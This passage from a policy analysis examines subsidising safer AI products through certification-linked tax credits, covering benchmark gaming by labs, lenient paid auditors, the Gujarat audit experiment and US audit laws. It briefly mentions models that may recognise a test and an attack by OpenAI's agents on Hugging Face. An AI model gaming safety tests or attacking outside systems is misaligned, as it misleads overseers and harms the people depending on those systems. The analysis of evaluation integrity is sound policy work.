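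If the developer earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and faces no fine, exposure would have to cost it $1.1 billion in sales to deter it from cheating. A company that sells to banks and hospitals might lose that much if customers stopped trusting its safety claims. The threat of losing sales is most likely to deter outright deception, such as submitting one model and secretly selling another.

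The threat of customers punishing a company is weaker where the rules allow the conduct. Arena lets developers privately test several variants of a model, and MLCommons gives them practice prompts for its safety benchmark. Customers may not punish a company for using either, even if its score rises more than its safety does. If later checks repeat the original test, customers are also unlikely to discover that gap.

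New votes or questions would make a false lead hard to maintain on the public leaderboard that Arbel proposes. But a lab can still present a misleading lead at launch, when many customers choose a model, as Meta's customised entry on Arena shows.

### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies already disagree about whether they can trust one another with a simple measure. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which a lab could go beyond only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

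If a model gives the actual next words, or pieces of words, in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions lower the number.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error on tasks. A lab could then make a model much more capable with little change in its perplexity.

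Kaplan's objection is a prediction, since no limit or payment depends on perplexity yet. A lab near the limit would also want its model to look less capable, which is the opposite of the incentive a safety credit would give applicants to make their models look safer.

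## Who would test AI products, and who would pay the tester?

A developer that cannot game a test may still be able to choose a lenient tester. ENERGY STAR has required outside certifiers since 2011, but manufacturers pay them. European carmakers also paid the laboratories that tested their cars. The AI audits that US states and the White House have arranged so far also let the developer choose and pay the auditor. An experiment with factories in India shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays the auditor.

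### Why a paid tester may be lenient

Suppose a testing company makes $400,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If it fails the developer's product, it may lose the contract and $2 million with it. If it passes a product that should have failed, it keeps the contract, but somebody may find out. Let V be the future profit that a fail would cost the tester, q the chance that somebody discovers a false pass, and L the tester's loss if they do. A false pass is profitable when

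V > qL.

With V at $2 million and q at 5%, honesty is the better choice only if discovery would cost the tester more than $40 million. A small testing company may not have that much to lose.

A developer can benefit from choosing its tester even if every tester is honest. Suppose five testers each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of getting a certificate. If it hires all five and shows only the best report, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Economists call this ratings shopping and know it best from credit ratings, where banks choose and pay the agencies that rate the securities they issue.

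Shopping for a tester helps a developer most when testers disagree. The scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared disagreed about the same answers. With differences that large, a developer could read the published methods and hire the tester with the most lenient scorer, without paying for five tests.

Competition between certifiers can also lower the standard itself. Suppose certifier A requires a model to refuse 90% of harmful requests, certifier B requires 80%, and either certificate earns the buyer a 10% credit. A developer whose model refuses 85% will go to B, and A loses the business unless it lowers its threshold. Without a subsidy, careful buyers might pay less for a product with B's certificate. The credit weakens that check because the tax office pays the same for both. A government can prevent this by setting one test and one threshold for all certifiers, so that they compete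 only on price and speed. They could still apply the test leniently.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made certain polluting factories hire private auditors, who measure air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compared this system with a redesigned one over two years. According to 3ie, which supported the study, 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat took part, and 233 of them got the new system.

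The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency then revisited a random sample of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

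The auditors whom plants had chosen systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. In about 29% of their audits, they wrongly reported that emissions were within the limit. 3ie reports that the new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, which would bring 29% down to about 6%. The plants in the new system also reduced their pollution. The state was using the audits to enforce its limits, so a plant could no longer rely on a false report to hide a violation.

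Random assignment and the fixed fee bring V close to zero, because an auditor neither gains nor loses future work by failing a plant. The repeat checks raise q, and the bonus adds to L. But the researchers introduced the first three changes together, so comparing the two groups of plants cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only one of them might get a much smaller effect. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports that Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

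Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a pollutant that a second agency could measure again with the same kind of instrument, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and few qualified testers. If only two firms can test for biological misuse, a developer randomly assigned to one or the other each time will still have many chances to build friendly relationships with both.

Repeat checks should work for AI if both testers use the same scorer and test the same version of the model. Suppose one tester reports that a model refuses 92% of 400 harmful requests, and a second tester finds 84% on 400 new requests of the same kind. The gap is about three and a half standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce, so the regulator should ask the first tester for an explanation. A second result of 90% would be unremarkable. If the provider updated the model between the two tests, the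 gap may have nothing to do with the first tester's honesty.

### What California enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, called them a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits", according to CIO Dive.

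The first law, SB 813, creates a class of approved testers called independent verification organisations. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how testers can apply, what qualifies them and when they lose their status. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a tester may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. Most of the conflict of interest remains, because a tester that fails a client receives this year's full fee but can still lose next year's contract. V is therefore as large as before.

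Each applicant also proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two approved verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same model. *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June version of the bill, which would have had a state commission write two common standards. One was a legal minimum, and the other was an "advanced safety standard" for products that substantially exceed that minimum. The advanced standard could have become the basis for a certificate, but the final law contains neither standard.

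SB 813 started out much closer to a certification-linked subsidy. An early version, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private bodies certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. That protection could have been worth a lot of money to developers, giving them the same reason to look for a lenient certifier as a tax credit would. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the final law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

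The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not review systems they designed or ran for the client. They also may not assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the client within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe what they could not examine, and anyone can report misconduct to the state.

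These rules also have gaps. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer soon afterward therefore has a reason to be lenient. Under the law, reasonable pay for an audit is also not by itself a conflict of interest, and licensed accountants count as independent if they follow their profession's own standards.

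### Illinois and the White House

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed the first law in any US state that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework, and the developer must publish a summary. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

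The White House's arrangement is voluntary but will start sooner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

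On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, so an auditor hired in December will start work a month before those standards have to be in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have no deadline for finishing the audits.

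Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements. However, the accord, which is two pages long including a page for signatures, does leave these points undefined.

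### Certificates already on the market

Desai also describes AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Its owner, AIUC, and the American accountants' institute now offer it together with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The combination includes quarterly technical tests of the agents.

Quarterly retesting is frequent compared with appliance labels, where many certified models go years without a second test, but it still leaves a gap for AI. If a provider changes its agent at a random point in a 13-week quarter, customers will use the new version for an average of six and a half weeks before the next test. Short weekly tests would close most of that gap. Desai calls the combination a promising step but gives no figures on how many products have failed or whether certified agents cause fewer incidents.

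Other certificates cover a company's procedures. BSI, the British standards body, certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI work. A company can follow these procedures and still sell a model that is easy to misuse.

The European Union's AI Act lets companies certify their own compliance for many of the uses it classes as high-risk. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for instance, doesn't need an outside assessment. A subsidy tied to self-certification would have the same weakness as ENERGY STAR before 2011.

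### What serious testing costs

A fixed test is cheap to run. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts. If each prompt and its answer take 1,000 tokens in total, at $10 per million tokens, the test costs $120 in usage fees. A few AI judges would add a few hundred dollars. The expensive parts are writing new prompts, having experts attack the product, and checking the scores.

An open-ended investigation costs far more, even without counting staff pay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR's findings may be entirely sound, but a tester that depends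 on free credits from the company it is investigating can do only as much work as that company will fund.

Supervising the testers also costs money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of California's register, reports the state agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year.

These sums are small compared with the total subsidy. If the government set aside 1% of $200 million in credits, the resulting $2 million would cover the computing for five inquiries like METR's. But a provider with $2 million in eligible sales would get a 10% credit of $200,000, half the computing cost of one such inquiry. Small providers would stay out of the scheme if every provider had to pay for a test on that scale. A pool funded by 1% of all credits could pay for their tests too.

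### Proposals for independent testers

Most current proposals try to make testers more competent and accountable but still let developers hire them. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a government centre license verifiers, set conflict-of-interest rules, receive verifiers' results and revoke the licences of those that break the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The threat of losing a licence raises L, and a centre that sees every verifier's results could spot one that never fails a developer. But verifiers would still compete for developers' business.

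The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups want AI auditors to be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct and must keep company information confidential. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, they called the existing AI auditing market "virtually non-existent." Their members would have to pay for audits, so they have a financial reason to say so, but Desai, who sells audits, also wants minimum qualifications and independent reviews of auditors' work.

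In June 2026, Anthropic, itself a developer, made the proposal closest to the Gujarat design. The California committee's analysis quotes Anthropic's framework, under which evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, would see unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and could publish their disagreements. Anthropic also suggests that the government fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding.

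Pooled funding removes the developer's power to withhold a fee but not its power to choose the tester. If the pool pays testers for each job, they still need developers to pick them. The Gujarat system removed both powers. The committee's summary of Anthropic's framework does not mention assigning evaluators at random.

Random assignment has two drawbacks for AI. A developer would have to show its models and safeguards to a company it did not choose, which might also work for a rival. A random draw might also assign an expert in chemical weapons to a product whose main danger is bad medical advice. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping a separate list of testers for each hazard and letting a developer reject one tester for a stated reason, but not several, because developers would then be choosing their testers again.

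### Which arrangement could support a subsidy now?

None of the existing arrangements gives a government a product certificate that it could safely attach money to.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | What the tester examines | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Whether the developer's controls work | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Illinois law | The developer | Compliance with the state's AI safety law | From January 1, 2028 |
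| California laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | Mainly controls needed to comply with state law | Verifier rules by 2028, register by 2029 |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | The company seeking the certificate | Company controls and the behaviour of AI agents | Available now |

The accord and the Illinois law mostly concern how a developer manages risk. An audit can correctly find that a developer followed its safety framework even if the framework is weak. A subsidy scheme could still usefully require these audits for entry, since a company without working controls is unlikely to notice when an update makes its product less safe. California's verifiers could assess a model's risks directly, but the law requires the state to announce that it endorses no AI system. A tax credit based on their reports would in effect be an endorsement, so the state would have to set a common test first.

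AIUC-1 is the closest to what a subsidy needs, because it tests products and repeats the tests. A government could adopt its methods for a small trial, but should not accept certificates from testers that applicants hired, at least until someone outside the industry has repeated a random sample of the tests and published how often the results agree.

A government that wanted to start in 2027 would do better to hire the testers itself. It could draw up a short list of testers for one hazard, assign them to products at random, pay them a fixed fee from the credit's budget, and have a public laboratory repeat perhaps one test in five. The UK AI Security Institute already tests safeguards against misuse. Public testers would also have a conflict of interest, because a government that wants its national AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not want one of them to fail. Publishing every result,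 including those of the repeat tests, would make that pressure easier to detect.

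## Which subsidy rules would keep their meaning longest?

A government with a sound test and independent testers still has to decide which results qualify a product for a subsidy, how much to pay, and for how long. It could combine several of the following rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility moves up as products improve | Paying for a grade that nearly every product has | Developers can't be sure how long they will qualify | The scale runs out at the top, or officials move the line too slowly |
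| Certificates expire | Passes that outlive the test | Repeated testing | Developers renew just before the test gets stricter |
| Test questions are secret and change | Training on the answers | New questions for every round | Models may still recognise a test |
| The payment rises with the score | Stopping at the threshold, and losing everything through bad luck | A test precise enough to justify each step | Every extra point is worth gaming |
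| Part of the payment waits for later results | Paying in full for a product that later fails | Developers have to finance the delay | Failures stay hidden |
| The subsidy has an end date or a budget cap | Spending that grows with the pass share | Less certainty for developers | Legislators renew it late or cancel it early |

### Eligibility that moves with the market

Under the European Union's labelling law, subsidy eligibility can change without an amendment. A member state that subsidises a labelled product must aim the subsidy at the two highest "significantly populated" classes, or at higher ones. If most dishwashers are in classes D and E and manufacturers then release many C models, the subsidy should move up to C and D. Officials can find these classes in the EU's product database. The European Commission reports that four member states use the same or a very similar criterion to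 decide which heating systems get a reduced rate of value-added tax.

The law does not define how many models make a class significantly populated, although the Commission has issued guidance. Suppose 3% of models are in class B, 8% in C, 20% in D and 39% in E. If a class needs 5% of models to count, the top two are C and D, and a subsidy for those classes and above covers 31% of models. If a class needs 10%, the top two are D and E, and the subsidy covers 70%.

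The rule also stops working once class A fills up. With 90% of washing-machine models in class A, a member state can follow the rule and still subsidise nearly every machine on sale. The eligibility threshold can't rise until the Commission rescales the label, which takes years. If every available product is poor, the rule can still direct money to the best of them. An AI scheme that copied the rule would need a minimum score as well, so that an unsafe product couldn't earn a credit just by outscoring worse ones.

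The United States had a different moving rule in section 25C of the *Internal Revenue Code*, which covered 30% of the cost of certain home improvements, up to $2,000 a year for heat pumps. A heat pump had to meet the highest efficiency tier, "not including any advanced tier", that the Consortium for Energy Efficiency had in force on January 1 of the year of installation. Congress let a private body decide which heat pumps qualified for the subsidy.

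The Consortium for Energy Efficiency (2024) is a nonprofit whose members include managers of energy-saving programs, research organisations and efficiency advocates. In October 2024, its board approved new requirements, including a new advanced tier for some heat pumps and a stricter one for some heat-pump water heaters. The law ignored tiers labelled "advanced" when determining who received the credit, so the consortium could recognise better products without making the credit harder to get.

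The new requirements took effect less than twelve weeks after the consortium published them. Someone who ordered a heat pump in November and had it installed in January could lose the credit if the model met only the old tier. Manufacturers followed the process closely. The heating manufacturer Rheem says in its notice *Updated CEE Electric HVAC Specification* (2024) that its government affairs team works closely with the consortium on future requirements. It lists as a notable point that heat pumps kept a lower cooling requirement. That doesn't show that Rheem won the concession, and a standards body needs to know what manufacturers can build.

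The tax credit also led the EPA to weaken another label. For 2025, the agency lowered the heat-pump requirements for Most Efficient, ENERGY STAR's stricter award, to match the credit's. It acknowledges in *ENERGY STAR Most Efficient 2025 Stakeholder Comments & Responses* (2024) that the change made the award easier to earn. It explains that taxpayers had claimed credits on less than 10% of heat pumps bought in 2023, and it blames confusion about which models qualified. Several commenters objected that an award for the best products should not follow a weaker standard. A simpler list may well have helped buyers, but they could no longer use the award to find the very best models.

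A legislature can refer to an outside standard without accepting every revision at once. Before Congress rewrote section 25C in 2022, insulation only had to meet a building code from 2009. The new version used the code in force two years before the year of installation, which gave manufacturers time to adapt. An AI law could use a shorter delay, such as six months, and require a public agency to approve each revision. It could also limit in advance how strict or lenient the threshold can be, for instance by requiring that between 10% and 40% of products can meet it.

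### An illustrative two-year budget

Suppose businesses buy $10 billion of AI services every half-year and the credit is 10%. For simplicity, all products have equal sales, so the pass share is also the certified share of sales. It rises from 10% to 35%, 70% and 95% over four half-years. With a fixed threshold, the credit costs

10% × $10 billion × (0.10 + 0.35 + 0.70 + 0.95) = $2.1 billion.

Almost half of that, $950 million, is paid out in the last half-year, when learning whether a product is certified gives a buyer only 0.29 bits of information.

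Now suppose officials raise the threshold after one year and the pass share goes through 10% and 35% again. The cost falls to

10% × $10 billion × (0.10 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.35) = $0.9 billion.

The $1.2 billion saving depends on developers responding to the second threshold as they did to the first. Suppose a developer with 5% of the market spends $60 million to qualify at the start of the second half-year. Its customers earn $50 million in credits every half-year, and it captures half of that by raising its prices. Under the fixed threshold, it collects $25 million three times and gains $15 million overall. If its model fails the new test after the reset, it collects $25 million only once and loses $35 million.

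A developer that sees the reset coming may not invest, and then the pass share never reaches 35%. Officials can reduce this risk by honouring existing certificates for a set period. The table compares two such guarantees with a cap of $350 million per half-year, which lowers the credit rate when claims exceed it. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the last column shows what the developer collects before subtracting its $60 million investment.

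| Rule | 1st half-year | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total cost | Developer collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 100 | 350 | 700 | 950 | 2,100 | 75 |
| Reset after one year | 100 | 350 | 100 | 350 | 900 | 25 |
| Reset, certificates last 12 months | 100 | 350 | up to 350 | up to 350 | up to 1,150 | 50 |
| Reset, certificates last 18 months | 100 | 350 | up to 450 | up to 600 | up to 1,500 | 75 |
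| Fixed threshold with a cap | 100 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 1,150 | 47 |

The costs with guarantees are upper limits because some products with old certificates will also pass the new test. With an 18-month guarantee, the developer earns as much as it would under a fixed threshold, and the government still saves at least $600 million. The developer's earnings under the fixed threshold are probably overstated here, since it would have to pass more of the credit on to customers as its rivals qualified.

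The cap limits spending without requiring a new test, but certified products still come to make up most sales, and developers cannot know the credit rate in advance. With 95% of sales eligible, the rate falls to about 3.7%. Paying 10% until the money ran out would be worse, because it would favour customers ready to claim on the first day, many of whom would have bought a certified product anyway.

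None of these calculations shows whether the products became safer, and a reset does not repair a test that developers have learned to game.

### Certificates that expire and questions that change

Certificates that expire, like Euro NCAP's car ratings, also change what happens when officials do nothing. Under a fixed threshold, certified developers keep their credit until someone revises the test. If certificates expire after 12 months and no approved test exists by then, the credit stops. This gives these developers a reason to want a new test, although they may still lobby for an easy one.

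When officials announce a stricter test, developers will hurry to renew under the old one. A 12-month certificate issued the day before the change keeps the old standard in use for almost another year. Officials can prevent this by making all certificates expire on the same date, or by refusing early renewals after they announce the new test.

AI products also change between tests. The European Union treats an appliance as a new model if a change affects its label. If a software update would worsen the label rating of an appliance already in use, the supplier has to ask for the customer's explicit consent, and the customer must be able to refuse without avoidable loss of function. Under the same rule, an AI provider would have to keep the certified version running for customers who wanted it. That takes computing power. An old version may also lack protection against newly discovered attacks,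 so a certifier would have to exempt urgent security fixes.

Testing all products at the same time greatly reduces the number of secret questions a certifier needs. Suppose 20 products each need a 400-question test twice a year. If developers can choose their own dates and no question may go to more than one product, the certifier needs 16,000 new questions a year. If it tests every product on the same two days with the same questions, it needs 800. But a model released the day after a test waits six months for its certificate. A small reserve of questions could cover a few urgent cases.

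Officials also have to keep the threshold equally demanding when the questions change. They could run several open-weight models on their own computers, where the developers cannot see the questions, and give them both the old and new tests. If these models average 82% on the old test and 78% on the new one, a threshold of 85% should become roughly 81%. The adjustment is approximate because the new questions may be harder for some kinds of model than for others.

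### Paying by the point

Test scores are too noisy for a large payment to depend on a single percentage point. If a model would pass 80% of all possible questions, its score on a 400-question test has a standard error of two percentage points. With a threshold of 80%, chance would determine whether the example developer's customers get $50 million that half-year or nothing.

A gradual payment reduces that gamble. Let the credit rate r depend on the score s, both in per cent, so that

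r = 10 × (s − 70) / 20

for scores between 70 and 90, with no credit below 70 and the full 10% above 90. A model that scores 80 earns a 5% credit, worth $25 million. An error of two points changes this by $5 million instead of $50 million. With 12,000 questions the standard error falls to 0.37 points, worth less than $1 million.

However, the gradual payment makes each additional point between 70 and 90 worth $2.5 million, so developers have a reason to game the test at any score in that range. With a single threshold at 80, a developer that scores 85 gains nothing from inflating its result. The gradual payment also does not prevent label inflation, because once every product scores above 90, every buyer gets the full credit. Officials would have to raise both ends of the range as products improved.

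US tax law already contains payments of this kind, such as the clean fuel production credit, which rises as a fuel's contribution to global warming falls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), Congress extended this credit by two years in 2025 but stopped counting emissions from indirect changes in land use, such as farmers elsewhere clearing land to replace crops that went into fuel. A fuel can now earn a larger credit without becoming cleaner, so the law needs to protect the scoring method as well as the payment schedule.

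### Keeping some of the money back

Recovering a credit from thousands of customers would be difficult. It would be easier if the provider took the credit off the bill and claimed the money from the government. Electric-car buyers could similarly transfer their tax credit to the dealer at the time of sale (IRS, *FAQs for modification of sections 25C, 25D, 25E, 30C, 30D, 45L, 45W*, 2025). The government could pay the AI provider half immediately, and the rest a year later if the product had passed its unannounced retests.

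For the developer in the example, the government would hold $50 million at any time once the scheme was fully running. If the developer borrows at 8%, the delay costs it $4 million a year. A young company that must pay investors 20% would lose $10 million a year on the same amount, so a small-company exemption or a shorter delay might be fair.

Holding money back makes a penalty easy to collect, even from a company that has since gone bankrupt. But $50 million would not deter much gaming if companies were unlikely to be caught, so the scheme would still need effective retests and fines.

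Penalties for incidents are harder to design, because a developer that loses $50 million by reporting an accident has a strong reason to keep quiet. The government could deduct less if the developer reports a problem promptly and the full amount if someone else discovers it. It would also have to identify the version responsible. From 2025, section 25C required buyers to put a product identification number on their tax returns. An AI invoice could similarly record the certified version the customer used.

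### Who would resist a stricter test?

When only 10% of products pass, certified developers benefit from a strict test because it keeps their rivals out. If a new threshold might exclude them too, they have reason to want an easier test. Officials should therefore expect complaints both that the test is too strict and that it is too lax, and should not treat either complaint as evidence of the test's quality.

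Appliance makers have similarly mixed interests. Walton (2026) reports in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* that manufacturers welcomed a proposal to make the federal standard-setting process more predictable. But they did not want the changes to "apply retroactively to standards already finalized", presumably because many had already redesigned products to meet them. Efficiency advocates objected that the changes would sacrifice energy savings. For AI, publishing the dates of future test revisions several years ahead would give developers the predictability they reasonably want, without promising a fixed threshold.

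Frequent testing is hardest on small developers. Let T be what a developer pays for tests each half-year. If it captures half of a 10% credit, certification pays for the tests only when its half-yearly sales exceed

T / (0.10 × 0.50) = 20T.

If the tests cost $50,000, the developer needs $1 million in sales. If they cost $500,000, it needs $10 million, not counting anything it spends on making the product safer. A subsidy that attracted only large providers might reduce competition, which would let those providers keep more of the credit.

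The government could pay for the first test and charge only developers whose products are later found to break the rules. The European Union already lets national authorities recover the cost of inspections and laboratory tests from suppliers of non-compliant products. Charging this way protects honest small firms, but some developers might enter weak models repeatedly, hoping to pass by luck. A limit of one free attempt per test round would discourage that.

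Scores close to the threshold need a second test. If the threshold is 80% and a developer scores between 76% and 84% on 400 questions, the certifier could repeat the test with several thousand new questions before deciding. The certifier should retest developers that narrowly passed as well as those that narrowly failed, because otherwise developers that passed by luck would keep their certificates.

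### The end of section 25C

An end date is supposed to force legislators to check whether a subsidy still works. Congress mostly renewed the section 25C tax credit late. Amendment notes in the *Internal Revenue Code* show that the renewals of 2013, 2014, 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2022 all came after the credit had expired. The renewal of February 2018 covered only 2017, which was already over. Except for people who had bought in the hope of a renewal, everyone who collected the credit for 2017 would have bought without it.

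The 2022 law also extended the credit until the end of 2032, long enough for manufacturers to plan around it. But on July 4, 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act ended it for equipment installed after December 31 of that year, giving manufacturers less than six months' notice. The Senate had voted 51 to 49 against an amendment to keep the credit, according to the Office of Senator Shaheen's *Summary of Select Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill*.

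ENERGY STAR has survived so far. The White House budget proposed in 2025 contained no money for the program at the EPA, and the administration considered ending or privatising it, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration seeks to eliminate or privatize the Energy Star program* (2025). Congress instead passed a spending law, signed by President Trump on January 23, 2026, that set aside at least $33 million for the program through September, according to Facilities Dive.

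In March 2026, the EPA agreed to hand leadership of ENERGY STAR to the Department of Energy. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted that the agreement did not settle whether or how the program's funding would move with it. In April, Utility Dive's *Congress presses DOE’s Wright on Energy Star, permitting reform* (2026) reported that the department's 2027 budget request had no line for ENERGY STAR. The House Appropriations Committee proposed about $33 million for 2027, still through the EPA, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*. Freedman's *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (2026) reports that the two agencies had finalised their transition plan by early September.

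Cutting the label would save far less money than repealing the credit. The Congressional Research Service estimates that repealing section 25C will save $21.2 billion through fiscal year 2034, or about $2.4 billion a year, roughly 70 times ENERGY STAR's annual funding. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and ENERGY STAR also had decades of support from manufacturers and retailers. Still, an AI certificate would be safer if buyers found it useful without a credit and if a separate law funded it. Legislators could then cancel the credit without closing the testing program.

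A subsidy law can also protect investment that developers have already made by including a commitment to honour existing certificates until they expire, even if Congress repeals the credit. With 12-month certificates this commitment would cost fairly little, though a later Congress could still break it.

### Could the same money do more elsewhere?

The reset with 12-month certificates costs up to $1.15 billion over two years. Spent on a 25% research credit, the rate Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, the same money would support $4.6 billion of safety research. If the credit prompted only a fifth of that research, it would add $920 million of new research, so direct grants could add more. If grants do not replace developers' own spending, a credit adds more research than grants of the same total value only when the share of research it prompts exceeds the credit rate.

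Research funding does not depend on having a valid product test, and it can pay for developing one. Grants for test questions, scoring methods and independent replication would benefit every later policy, but they would do little to make developers use the findings.

Public procurement puts more direct pressure on products. Arbel proposes that companies that lead on safety get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, and access to government data for safety research. A public agency that buys an AI service can test it with the agency's own instructions and tools, inspect what it does in daily use, and stop paying if it fails. Under a general tax credit, most private customers would not let the tax office do any of this.

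If agencies paid 10% more for safer services, $1.15 billion would cover the premium on $11.5 billion of purchases. The government needs these services anyway, so only the premium could be wasted. However, agencies may not buy enough AI to influence every developer, and a model that suits a tax office may not suit a hospital. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading lab. The dispute also suggests that a government may use its purchasing power for purposes other than safety.

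Mandatory minimum standards have the best record in energy policy. The European Commission estimates that minimum standards and labels together cut the average household's energy bills by about €317 in 2024, with labels responsible for 27% of the savings and minimum standards for most of the rest. This split is rough because the two policies affect each other, but it is consistent with the simulation by Doganoglu and colleagues, in which banning the worst refrigerators saved much more energy than subsidising the best.

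A minimum standard reaches developers that would never apply for a certificate, and the government does not have to pay customers who would have bought a safe product anyway. But a developer that fails loses access to the whole market instead of a 10% credit, so it has more reason to game the test. A mistake by the tester also does more damage, so the government needs stronger evidence to ban a product than to withhold a credit.

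Minimum standards can lose political support as well. In June 2026 the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal to end many federal appliance standards. Standards that stay in law may go unenforced. Beveridge & Diamond found little public evidence of federal enforcement in the 14 months before the department sued a manufacturer in March 2026.

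The best policy depends on how well officials can test for the hazard. If they have no reliable test, grants are a better use of the money. Once they can test a product thoroughly in their own offices, procurement lets them reward safety on a small scale and discover mistakes before spending much. For a serious danger with a reliable test, such as a chatbot that helps people make chemical weapons, a minimum standard makes more sense than paying customers to avoid the dangerous product. A buyer's credit is best kept for improvements that go beyond the legal minimum, mostly benefit third parties, and are still rare among products.
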